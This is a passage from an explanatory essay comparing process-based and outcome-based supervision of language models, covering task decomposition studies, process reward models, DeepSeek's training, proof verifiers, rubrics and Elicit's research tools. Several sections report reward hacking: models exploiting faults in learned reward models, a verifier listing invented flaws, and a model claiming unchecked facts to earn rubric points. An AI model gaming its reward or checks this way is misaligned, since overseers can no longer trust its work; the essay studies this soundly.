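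The same researchers also measured how much human advice about splitting tasks helps. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with the recursive method, in which it chose its own steps, and 65.6% with hints about how to break the problems down. Results varied widely by subject. When the model chose its own steps, its score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. With the hints, it beat the plain model in every subject. This is some of the best recent evidence for Ought's view that people's understanding of how a task fits together can make a strong model better.

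The advantage may not last, because developers can train models to split tasks well. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model on 1,000 records of a larger model using the method. The small model's scores rose by a median of 28%, even though the training tasks were unrelated to the tests.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two Chinese open models and 20 questions in each condition. On the label-counting task, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% alone, 42.1% with one level of calls and 33.7% with two. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% with one level and 55.0% with two. DeepSeek's 0% is misleading because in an early run it found the answers but wrote them as long explanations, which the automatic scoring rejected. Some of its apparent gain may therefore come from better formatting.

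On a much easier task, finding a phrase in a long text, DeepSeek working alone answered every question correctly, taking 3.6 seconds per question. With two levels of calls, it got 70% right and took 344.5 seconds per question. When one question asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text, the model instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. These are small samples from single runs, but a drop from 100% to 70%, along with a roughly hundredfold increase in time, is hard to attribute to chance.

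Extra levels helped GPT-5 but didn't reliably help Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model whose score for counting labels fell from 48.0% with one level to 26.0% with two. Zhang and colleagues found that it often wrote faulty code, and every further level gave those faults more chances to spread. Kimi K2's losses suggest that splitting can also hurt a model that can already handle the whole task, because it has little to gain and can still lose information between the pieces.

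Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in a much larger comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which tested 260 combinations of model, task and design using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and computing budget, and fixed how the agents in each team communicated. On financial analysis, which divides into fairly separate enquiries, a team with a central coordinator beat the single agent by 80.8% in relative terms. On planning in a game, where each move depends on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

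Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task. If that holds, a given task gains less from splitting as models improve, and process-based systems have to keep moving to harder tasks to stay ahead. But the threshold is only a tendency, since the statistical model behind it explained less than 40% of the variation in results.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a coordinator that checked the work amplified them by a factor of 4.4. Coordinated teams still did badly at the planning game, so a coordinator doesn't make up for dividing a task poorly.

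### Fixed workflows and trained agents

Programmers have two common ways of using a model to fix bugs. In a fixed workflow, they decide the steps in advance, such as finding the relevant files, editing them and writing a test. An agent explores the code, makes changes and decides for itself when to stop. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both with a model they developed at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests that show whether a fix works.

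The workflow solved 60.4% of the bugs. After further training on 5,000 recorded agent runs, the same model solved 48.6% as an agent. However, the workflow produced 40 possible fixes and 40 tests for each bug and kept the fix that did best on the tests, while the agent had one attempt. With one fix and one test, the workflow solved 48.0%. Its advantage therefore came from extra attempts and a way to choose between them, much like running the ten-step task twice. The agent was also not strong by the standards of the time, since it only matched a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from almost a year earlier.

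The workflow was also less process-based than it looks. People chose the steps, but when the team used reinforcement learning to improve the model's editing, the reward depended only on whether the tests gave the right result. Yang and colleagues also saw the workflow as a stage in training, not the final product. They used it to teach the model skills such as finding bugs and checking its own work, which made it easier to train as an agent that chooses its own steps. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a 2026 paper on an Nvidia model, describes a similar stage and reports that reinforcement learning in a fixed workflow also made the model better as an agent. Its developers used end-to-end training for agents too, with rewards for code that ran correctly.

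Comparisons from 2026 mostly favour a single agent on cost, and often on accuracy. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares one agent with a pair, in which a planner writes instructions and an executor follows them. With weaker models, the pair did slightly better than the single agent's average of 72.7%, but it cost 80 cents per task instead of 56. The paper concludes that splitting the work this way mainly makes up for a model's limited ability to reason about complicated tasks, and that the advantage doesn't grow as models improve.

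*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) compared a workflow with a single agent, giving both the same computing budget and the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, without extra training. The single agent won on two sets of questions about long documents, by 48.0% to 40.5% and by 38.0% to 33.0%. With 200 questions in each set, chance could account for much of those gaps. After the researchers used their own software to make one of the sets harder, the workflow won by 51.6% to 12.3%. Splitting can therefore make a large difference on some tasks, but this result is little evidence of how common such tasks are. The workflow scored better on the harder questions than on the originals, so the changes probably suited it.

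*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that well-designed fixed workflows are often faster and more accurate than agents that choose each action as they go, and that the agents' costs are harder to predict. However, *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) warns that a workflow can improve accuracy on one benchmark but do worse across a wider range of tasks.

Some of the extra cost comes from keeping the steps separate. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one model performed every role in a workflow within a single conversation. It matched or slightly beat a team of separate agents built on the same model, and it cost much less because it could reuse its earlier computation. So the list of steps can help accuracy even when separate workers do not. But Ought wanted separate workers so that no hidden understanding could build up between steps, and in Anthropic's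 experiment the separate calls made the model much harder to mislead. A company that cares only about accuracy and price therefore has good reason to drop the separation, even though it did the most for safety.

Developers are also starting to train models to write the workflow. *FlowSteer* (2026) describes a model that only plans the steps, while a separate system carries them out and gives the answer. This setup beat a rival system whose planner could also answer directly, by an average of 4.8 points on tasks like those in training and 10.3 points on unfamiliar ones. The rival tended to answer complex questions too early, but the two systems also differed in other ways, so this may not explain the whole gap.

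In another method, from *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, a program repeatedly rewrites a workflow's code until the results stop improving. People can read every step of the finished workflow, which satisfies part of Ought's definition. But the steps were kept because they raised the score, and nobody had to judge whether they were sound.

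## Feedback on steps compared with feedback on answers

Suppose a customer buys four pens at £3 each and pays with a £20 note. A model works out the change like this:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = £14.
2. The change is 20 − 14 = £8.

Both lines are wrong, but the mistakes cancel out and the answer, £8, is right. Answer feedback rewards the solution, so training makes the model more likely to reason this way again. Step feedback marks line 1 as wrong. The two also differ when a model gets nine lines right and the tenth wrong. Answer feedback marks down all ten lines, while step feedback shows where the mistake is.

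Advocates of process-based AI hoped this extra information would make step feedback the better way to train models. The evidence supported them for a while, but the best-known method for training reasoning models, which came later, did not use step feedback.

### Training and using a process reward model

An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution's final answer is right, while a process reward model makes an estimate for every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the estimate for a step as

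$$p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$$

where $q$ is the problem, $x_{1:t-1}$ are the earlier steps and $p_t$ is the probability that step $x_t$ is correct. To build one, developers have people label the steps in solutions that a model has written, then fine-tune a language model to predict the labels. They can multiply the step probabilities to get one score for the whole solution. If a solution's three steps score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40, its overall score is about 0.37.

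Developers can have a model write many solutions to the same problem and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the model unchanged, or they can use the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues had their model propose 96 versions of the next line, kept the version that the process reward model scored highest, and continued from there for up to 15 lines. They then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions.

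A faulty reward model causes much more harm in reinforcement learning than when developers only use it to pick among solutions. A fault sometimes makes them pick a bad solution, but when they train a model on the scores, it learns to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates.

### The early results

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and measured two error rates. One is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The other is the share of solutions in which people found a bad step, counting only solutions with a right final answer. The pen calculation would count as an error only on the second measure.

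| Training | How the team chose among solutions | Wrong answers | Bad steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
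| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The model trained on outcomes got nearly as many final answers right as the one that imitated human solutions, and it needed only five worked examples. But it reached right answers by bad reasoning much more often. The figures for bad steps are noisy because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to object to a solution, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

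Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. On simple sums, checking the steps is probably the easiest way to predict whether the answer will be right. The process reward model also benefited from outcome training, because the team had only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from the outcome model's weights.

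OpenAI tried again with far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), using GPT-4 and a harder set of competition problems called MATH. People marked each line of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team mostly showed the labelers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

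The process reward model solved 78.2% of 500 test problems by picking from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the process model as the number of solutions grew. On recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8% and estimates that a developer would otherwise need about eight times as much training computation to get it.

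The two large reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the kind of feedback, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step feedback still produced better reward models. They attributed the near-tie in the earlier DeepMind study to its small number of step labels, because in their own data step feedback moved ahead of answer feedback as the number of labels grew.

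Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", and cited Ought's essay when arguing that it is also safer. This was the best evidence yet for Ought's side, but the result was narrower than that phrase implies. They showed that step labels make a better judge of maths solutions, but they never trained the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't show that step feedback trains a better reasoner. The labelling also used final answers, both to choose which solutions people saw and as a reference for the people marking them. The team said it didn't know how far the result would extend beyond maths.

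### What human-written reasoning costs

OpenAI's labellers only judged lines that a model had already written. The Visible Thoughts Project asked people to write the reasoning themselves, which is closer to Ought's idea of having experts demonstrate good steps.

MIRI estimated that one 1,000-step adventure would be about 300,000 words long and take a skilled author two months. The full set of 100 would take about 20 author-years. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten adventures and a total of $1 million for the next hundred, or roughly 3 to 7 cents a word. It had tried to build the dataset privately in 2021, but the work went too slowly.

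In January 2022, MIRI published the first sample that met its standard, a partial adventure of 266 steps. In March 2023, MIRI cut its pay for new adventures from $20 to $10 a step. It stopped recruiting writers that October and closed the project seven months later.

MIRI never got enough data to test whether the data would make a model easier to understand. The project showed how hard such data is to buy, although the difficulty came from the lack of a leader as well as the price per word. Still, a method that needs thousands of pages of careful human thought is at a disadvantage against one that needs only problems with known answers.

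### DeepSeek's turn to answers

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a method of the cheaper kind. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of imitating human answers, and trained it by reinforcement learning on maths, coding and logic problems. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The training worked like this:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem.
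2. A program checks each final answer, or runs the code against tests. It also checks that the model has put its reasoning between the required markers.
3. The training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the rest of the group.
4. It makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 3 uses the formula

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

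where $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$ and std is the standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right and the formatting is the same throughout, each right solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The number applies to the whole solution, so a right answer that rests on two cancelling mistakes gets +1.73 as well.

On AIME 2024, an American maths contest, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Without human demonstrations, the model also learned to write much longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. Guo and colleagues had left out demonstrations because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

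The training produced far more text than the 30 million words of reasoning that MIRI had hoped to buy. Each update used 512 solutions. If each solution was 8,000 tokens long, ten updates would produce about 30 million words, and the training ran for 10,400 updates. Most of that text was of no use to a human reader, but the method didn't require anyone to read it.

Answer feedback needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If all 16 of its answers to a problem are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, that chance falls to 15%. This may be why Guo and colleagues saw no meaningful gains from the smaller models they tried first, and why step feedback looked more attractive in 2022, when models were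 weaker.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes computation and complicates the rest of training. They thought process reward models were good at ranking finished answers but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They gave no measurements for this and warned readers not to conclude that the approach can't work.

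The concern about reward hacking applies to any learned reward model, and DeepSeek also avoided outcome reward models on reasoning problems. It preferred checking answers with a program to having a network estimate whether they were good. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly criticizes process reward models for bringing back the weaknesses that checkable answers had removed.

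DeepSeek did reward some properties of the reasoning itself when training its final model, DeepSeek-R1. The earlier model had often mixed Chinese and English, so the team added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, a small, measured example of an alignment tax. The team judged helpfulness only on the summary shown to the user, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but judged harmlessness on the reasoning as well.

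By October 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) described the basic method as standard for maths, science and code, where a program that checks solutions replaces the reward model. American laboratories publish less about their training, so there is less evidence about them. The method depends on a reliable checker. Guo and colleagues had none for tasks such as writing, so they used human-written examples and only a few hundred updates of reinforcement learning. Ought's long-range forecasts and policy questions also lack a reliable checker.

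### Whether answers carry enough information

DeepSeek's success doesn't settle whether step feedback is better in principle, since answer feedback may have won only because it was cheap. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies the question mathematically and finds that step feedback has less of an inherent advantage than most people assumed.

Their argument resembles working out a restaurant's prices from its bills. Someone who sees only the total for each table can still work out what each dish costs, provided that customers order the dishes in enough different combinations. Jia and colleagues likewise look for a set of step scores whose sums match the known totals. If $H$ is the number of steps and $n$ the number of solutions with known totals, the error in judging a new way of behaving is at most about

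$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of scoring rules considered and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures coverage and is large if the new behaviour often leads to situations and actions that are rare in the data.

Mistakes in estimating individual steps can cancel out in one total, but comparing different totals can reveal them. Suppose the estimated price of soup is £2 too high and that of bread £2 too low. The estimates still match every bill with both, but some customers who order soup will then order something other than bread, and the estimates won't match their bills. The proof formalises this argument and requires the data to cover individual situations well, but not every complete sequence of steps, of which there may be exponentially more.

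The theorem applies less to language models than its conclusion suggests, because Jia and colleagues define the outcome as the sum of the true step scores. In the pen example, that sum would reflect the two bad steps, but a check of the final answer would not. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where answer feedback is most misleading.

Coverage is also a problem because, when a language model writes one token at a time, each situation includes all the text so far. Covering every situation therefore amounts to covering every complete solution, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss one common training method. Step feedback faces the same difficulty in their theory, so the theorem still doesn't favour it, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. The error bound also grows with $H^{3/2}$, so a task with ten times as many steps may need up to a thousand times as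 much data for the same guarantee. That factor would matter a lot to a developer, even though it is left out of the theorem's comparison.

### Step labels without people

Developers still use step feedback, but people now supply little of it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three sources of step labels: human annotation, sampled continuations and automated judges.

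With sampled continuations, a model finishes a partial solution several times. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, the latest step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. In the pen example, suppose the model continues eight times from "4 × 3 = £14" and two attempts correct the mistake and arrive at £8. Line 1 then scores 0.25. But every attempt that starts after line 2 already contains £8 and will probably repeat it, so line 2 scores close to 1. The wrong subtraction gets nearly full marks because it led to the right answer.

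Jia and colleagues recommend scoring a step by how much it improves the chance of success, and they prove that training on the chance itself can give a worse model. Their method is better for reaching right answers, but line 2 would still score well. In Ought's terms, these labels are outcome supervision spread over several steps. Using them is like teaching the business adviser which decisions made money, with a separate estimate for each decision.

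Several other methods also use steps mainly to reach better outcomes:

- PRIME, which the same survey describes, derives step rewards from answer labels alone.
- *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge only on whether its verdict about the final result is correct, and its ability to check steps improves as a by-product.
- *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores only to decide where to spend more attempts. The training reward still depends on the outcome.

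Some newer work is closer to what Ought wanted. *LeanPRM* (2026) derives feedback on written proofs from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses a program to check whether each step's output has the form specified for that step. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a model to judge each annotated step of a laboratory protocol and identify the type of error. These methods check whether a step is sound, though the checks on form would miss a well-formed step that makes no sense.

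Process reward models have proved fragile. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports earlier findings that they usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models asked to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on process reward models' scores can learn to exploit the reward models' faults, much as DeepSeek had said.

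### Models that check proofs

A mathematical proof has no final number to check, so DeepSeek returned to using a learned judge before the end of 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score proofs as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound overall with small errors or gaps, and 0 if fatally flawed. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score.

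The verifier could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right low score even if the problems it listed didn't exist. So the team trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems were real, and made the verifier's reward also depend on that check. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed just as accurate.

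The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. The proof counts for 76% of its reward and the assessment for 24%. A worthless proof rated perfect gets 0, a worthless proof with an accurate description of its flaws gets 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. Shao and colleagues found that this helped the model catch and fix its own mistakes before submitting a proof.

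With a lot of computation, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It began each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

This training rewards sound reasoning, which makes it process supervision in an important sense. But the verifier gives one score to a whole proof, and in mathematics the argument is itself the product, so one could equally call this outcome supervision with a demanding standard. The verifier doesn't score the thinking that comes before the proof. People also became less involved, and in the last two rounds the verifier and meta-verifier produced all the new labels. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements.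 Human approval therefore applied mostly to an early version of the verifier rather than to the steps, as Ought had wanted.

DeepSeek's change of course also weakens one of its earlier objections to learned reward models. In January it avoided them partly because retraining them was a burden. By November it was retraining its verifier every round as the proofs became harder to judge. DeepSeek evidently accepted the extra work once there was no answer for a program to check.

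Later systems have built on the idea, including a verifier described in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) that also learns from a meta-verifier's judgements. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. It beat GPT-5.5 set to its highest reasoning level. Assuming the checks err independently, if each had a 40% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, all eight would miss it less than 2% of the time. But if each check also rejected 5% of good proofs, only about two-thirds of good proofs would be accepted.

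### Rubrics for open-ended work

For essays, advice and research reports, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a model looks at seven ranked answers to each question and writes three to five criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The criteria stay fixed throughout training. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses people's preferences between reports to train the model that writes the rubrics. Another model scores reports against the rubrics, and those scores are used to train agents that search for information and write up what they find.

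A rubric for the iron review might give five points for relying on randomised trials, three for stating the dose and two for covering side effects. This is easier to understand than a single rating, and someone who disagrees with a criterion can change it. But the criteria usually apply to the finished report, so a model could earn the five points by writing that the trials were randomised without having checked. Ought's version has a separate step for that check. The judge may also be flawed, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes supervising how such judges reach their verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves.

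Rubrics are mostly outcome supervision, but they weaken Ought's argument that questions whose results take a long time to appear need process supervision. Developers can train on such questions immediately by grading the written answer against a rubric, without splitting it into steps that people approve.

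## How Elicit fared against rival research tools

Developers can now use rubrics to train a general model to plan its own searches and write a report. These agents compete directly with Elicit, which Ought built to show that a process-based system could win users on merit. Elicit was still in business in late 2026, with paying customers and a growing product, but its newest feature was also an agent that plans its own work.

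### From nonprofit project to company

Ought still offered Elicit for free in April 2023. That September, its board sold the intellectual property to a new company, and most of Ought's staff moved there. Ought (2023) said that three directors without a stake in the company, including Paul Christiano, made the decision with help from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Ought kept shares in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors.

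The new company was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A year earlier, Ought had thought that being for-profit would probably make good choices harder. The board now argued that Elicit needed investment to grow. Both organisations described their mission as helping people reason well, and neither announcement mentioned process supervision.

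Elicit raised $9 million in this first round. The venture fund Fifty Years led it, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among the investors. In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, in a round led by Spark Capital and Footwork.

Elicit's user counts don't all measure the same thing:

| Date | Elicit's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | over 200,000 | researchers using Elicit each month |
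| February 2025 | more than 400,000 | researchers using Elicit each month |
| October 2026 | over 5 million | researchers who "trust" Elicit, with no period given |

The first two figures show that monthly use doubled in about 17 months. The third, from Elicit's home page, may include everyone who ever signed up, so it doesn't show that use grew twelvefold after that.

Neither funding announcement gave a revenue figure, and user counts are a poor guide to revenue because the basic plan is free. In February 2026 Elicit charged $12 a month for its Plus plan, $49 for Pro, and $79 per person for teams. If 2% of 400,000 monthly users paid for Plus, Elicit would earn about $1.2 million a year. If they paid for Pro, it would earn about $4.7 million. Neowin's *Research AI tool Elicit gives free users unlimited searches, phases out credits* listed the same Plus and Pro prices in July 2024, although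 Pro had since gained full systematic reviews.

### The fixed workflow

Elicit's main product in 2025 was Systematic Review, which the company launched that February. It works much like Ought's procedure for reviewing the evidence on iron supplements. Elicit's staff chose the order of the steps, and language models do most of the work in each one.

| Step | What the software does | What the user can check or change |
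|---|---|---|
| Search | Ranks papers by how well their titles and abstracts match the question, then keeps the top 500 | The wording of the question. Users can also add papers they found elsewhere |
| Screening | Proposes criteria, judges each paper on every criterion, and combines the judgements into a score that must pass a cut-off | The criteria, the judgement on each one, and the final decision on any paper |
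| Data extraction | Fills in a table with a row for each paper and a column for each question | Every entry, with a link to the passage or table behind it |
| Report | Summarises the table and cites a source for each claim | Which papers and topics the report covers, and the sources it cites |

These figures describe the version of Elicit that Lau and Golder (2025) tested in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*. By October 2026 Elicit could find up to 1,000 relevant papers and analyse up to 20,000 data points at once. A related product, Reports, runs the same steps automatically and lets the user go back and edit each one.

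If a user asks whether iron supplements reduce tiredness, Elicit might propose including only randomised trials that involve adults and measure fatigue. The user can add that participants must not have anaemia, see which papers fail that criterion, and restore any that the software rejected by mistake. A user who doubts a number in the final table can click through to the sentence it came from.

Users do most of the checking through these links. Elicit has also customised its models to report what a paper states, rather than what is usually true of such papers, and to leave out an answer when confidence is low. But Elicit can't judge whether one study is more trustworthy than another, and it summarises a bad study in the same way as a good one. It can show rough signs of quality, such as sample size, study type and number of citations. Checking for bias was one of the main steps in Ought's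 iron example, but four years later Elicit still left most of it to the user.

### Other companies' models inside Elicit

Lau and Golder name GPT-3 as Elicit's underlying model in 2025, but that is probably out of date, since Elicit was already using GPT-3 in 2022. Elicit's help pages refer to "language models" that it has customised but don't name a supplier. The company had raised $31 million by early 2025, far too little to pretrain a leading model, so it almost certainly builds on models from larger companies.

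The language models in Elicit do the work that needs judgement, including proposing criteria, reading papers and writing summaries. Elicit supplies the sequence of steps, customisation, tables and links to sources. The papers came mainly from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. Elicit is therefore process-based in the way any language-model program can be, with understandable steps carried out by models that were trained end to end.

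### The move to agents

In December 2025 Elicit (2025) released its first research agents to paying users, saying that systematic reviews didn't meet every need. Someone comparing drugs may need regulators' files, press releases and trial registries as well as papers, and may want a table first and a summary later. Elicit contrasted the agents with "a rigid, linear process", although its best-known product was a linear process.

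The agent works like this:

1. It asks the user about the scope of the question, the sources to favour and the form of the answer.
2. It turns the request into a plan, which Elicit called a "systematic program" at the launch.
3. It carries out the plan step by step while the user watches which sources it consults.
4. If the question divides into separate parts, such as several competing drugs, it can give them to as many as ten sub-agents at once. The user can open each one's session and see its work.
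5. It delivers an answer with citations, and the user can ask for changes or further analysis.

This resembles the recursive method that Zhang and colleagues tested, in which the model chooses how to split the task and leaves a readable record. The user shapes the plan by answering questions and can follow the agent's work, but Elicit's guide to the agent doesn't mention a step where someone must approve the plan before it runs.

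Users also choose how much effort the agent spends, from "Fastest" to "Smartest". According to the guide, the agent is more likely at the highest level to detect that several papers describe the same participants, which makes the evidence thinner than it looks. A fixed workflow could run this check every time, but whether the agent runs it depends on which steps the model selects and on how much the user pays, since only the two most expensive plans include the highest level.

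In August 2026 Elicit relaunched the agent for "high-stakes decisions", mostly in drug development. It described a "proprietary harness" with built-in guidance on reasoning and "process verification". These phrases suggest that Elicit still cares whether the steps are sound, but the announcement doesn't explain what the software verifies or whether anyone trained the model on judgements of its steps. The agent is process-based in that it makes a readable plan and keeps a record people can inspect, but there is no public evidence that it meets the other half of Ought's definition, direct supervision of the reasoning steps.

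Elicit's guide still recommends the older approach, through Reports or Systematic Review, for questions that academic papers can answer in a standard format.

The product has reached some of the later milestones in Ought's 2022 timetable, the ones that didn't require decomposition, though one to two years late. Ought had wanted users to automate their own workflows in 2024. In August 2026, *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) announced skills, which let a team reuse an expert's way of working. A month later, *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) described agents that repeat a task every day or week and report back for review. Support for decisions, planned for 2025, arrived with the relaunched agent.

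### Independent tests of search and screening

Lau and Golder took four published reviews and checked whether Elicit could find the studies in them. They turned each review's question into a query, adjusted Elicit's screening criteria to match the review, and ran the fixed workflow in February and March 2025. They then asked the original reviewers whether any of Elicit's extra finds should have been included. The table shows what happened to every study known to qualify:

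| Review topic | Qualifying studies | Elicit kept | Missing from the 500 | Rejected in screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 16 | 31 | 11 |
| Value for money of exercise programmes | 51 | 13 | 27 | 11 |
| Drugs used with fertility treatment | 52 | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 16 | 21 | 8 |

On average, Elicit kept 39.5% of the qualifying studies, while the original searches had found 94.5%. The comparison favours the original reviews because they had found nearly all the studies known to qualify, and a study that both methods missed wouldn't be counted. Elicit also found 11 studies that the reviews had missed, many of them outside the standard medical databases. Even so, a systematic review that leaves out more than half the qualifying studies could reach the wrong conclusion.

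Elicit's precision, the share of its results that qualified, was 41.8% after automatic screening, compared with 7.55% for the original searches before any screening. Before screening, Elicit's precision was about 6% across the 500 papers it retrieved for each question, so its search alone was no more precise than the traditional ones.

Because Elicit shows its steps, Lau and Golder could see at which step it missed each study. Of the 125 studies it missed, 91 never reached screening. Semantic Scholar contained 76 of those 91, so most were missed because of ranking rather than a gap in the database. Ranking is also the step that users can inspect least. Lau and Golder found it less transparent and less reproducible than a conventional database search, where a librarian can publish the exact search terms for others to rerun.

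The screening mistakes were easier to understand. In the review of exercise programmes, nine of the 30 papers that Elicit accepted were published before 2015, although the criteria ruled them out. A line of ordinary code could have applied that rule. In another review, Elicit rejected a study that met every criterion because it scored exactly 4.8 and the cut-off required a higher score. To correct both mistakes, a user has to check the rejected papers in the table as well as the accepted ones.

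Other evaluations had similar results. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research on such tools, studies of Elicit repeatedly find higher precision and lower sensitivity than in completed reviews, and output that varies when users repeat a search. In one test that OwnYourAI summarised, three identical searches returned 246, 169 and 172 articles.

Researchers have responded by using Elicit as a supplement. For the 2026 review *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, the team also planned conventional searches, citing the finding that Elicit misses many relevant records. For one report, Elicit ranked 5,000 records and narrowed them to 20, which a researcher then checked by hand. Elicit couldn't open the full text of ten of them.

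### Tests of data extraction

Elicit has done better at extracting data from papers than at search. In 2024 a team led by Scott Spillias at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared it with two simple ways of using GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, one with a single call to the model and the other with several. Each collected data for a review about managing fisheries, with human extractors as the baseline. According to Elicit's summary of the study, Elicit gave better answers than both alternatives and almost never failed to find information that was there. It sometimes included details that the human extractors had missed, such as some of the countries in a paper.

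This comparison is useful because it sets a specialised product against the kind of model a user could call directly, but it covers only one subject and a model from 2024. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki's overall assessment, Elicit's extraction is imperfect and varies by field, so people still need to verify it.

VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm and Elicit customer, also checked Elicit's entries against experts' manual extraction and found 99.4% of the entries accurate. The firm expanded a review of educational programmes from 50 papers to 550. Elicit published this result as a customer story, so it probably comes from one of the more successful uses.

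### The company's own tests

In Elicit's own screening test on 58 published reviews, the software kept 93.6% of the relevant papers and rejected 62.8% of the irrelevant ones. The company traced half of the wrong rejections to badly written criteria, which a careful user would presumably fix.

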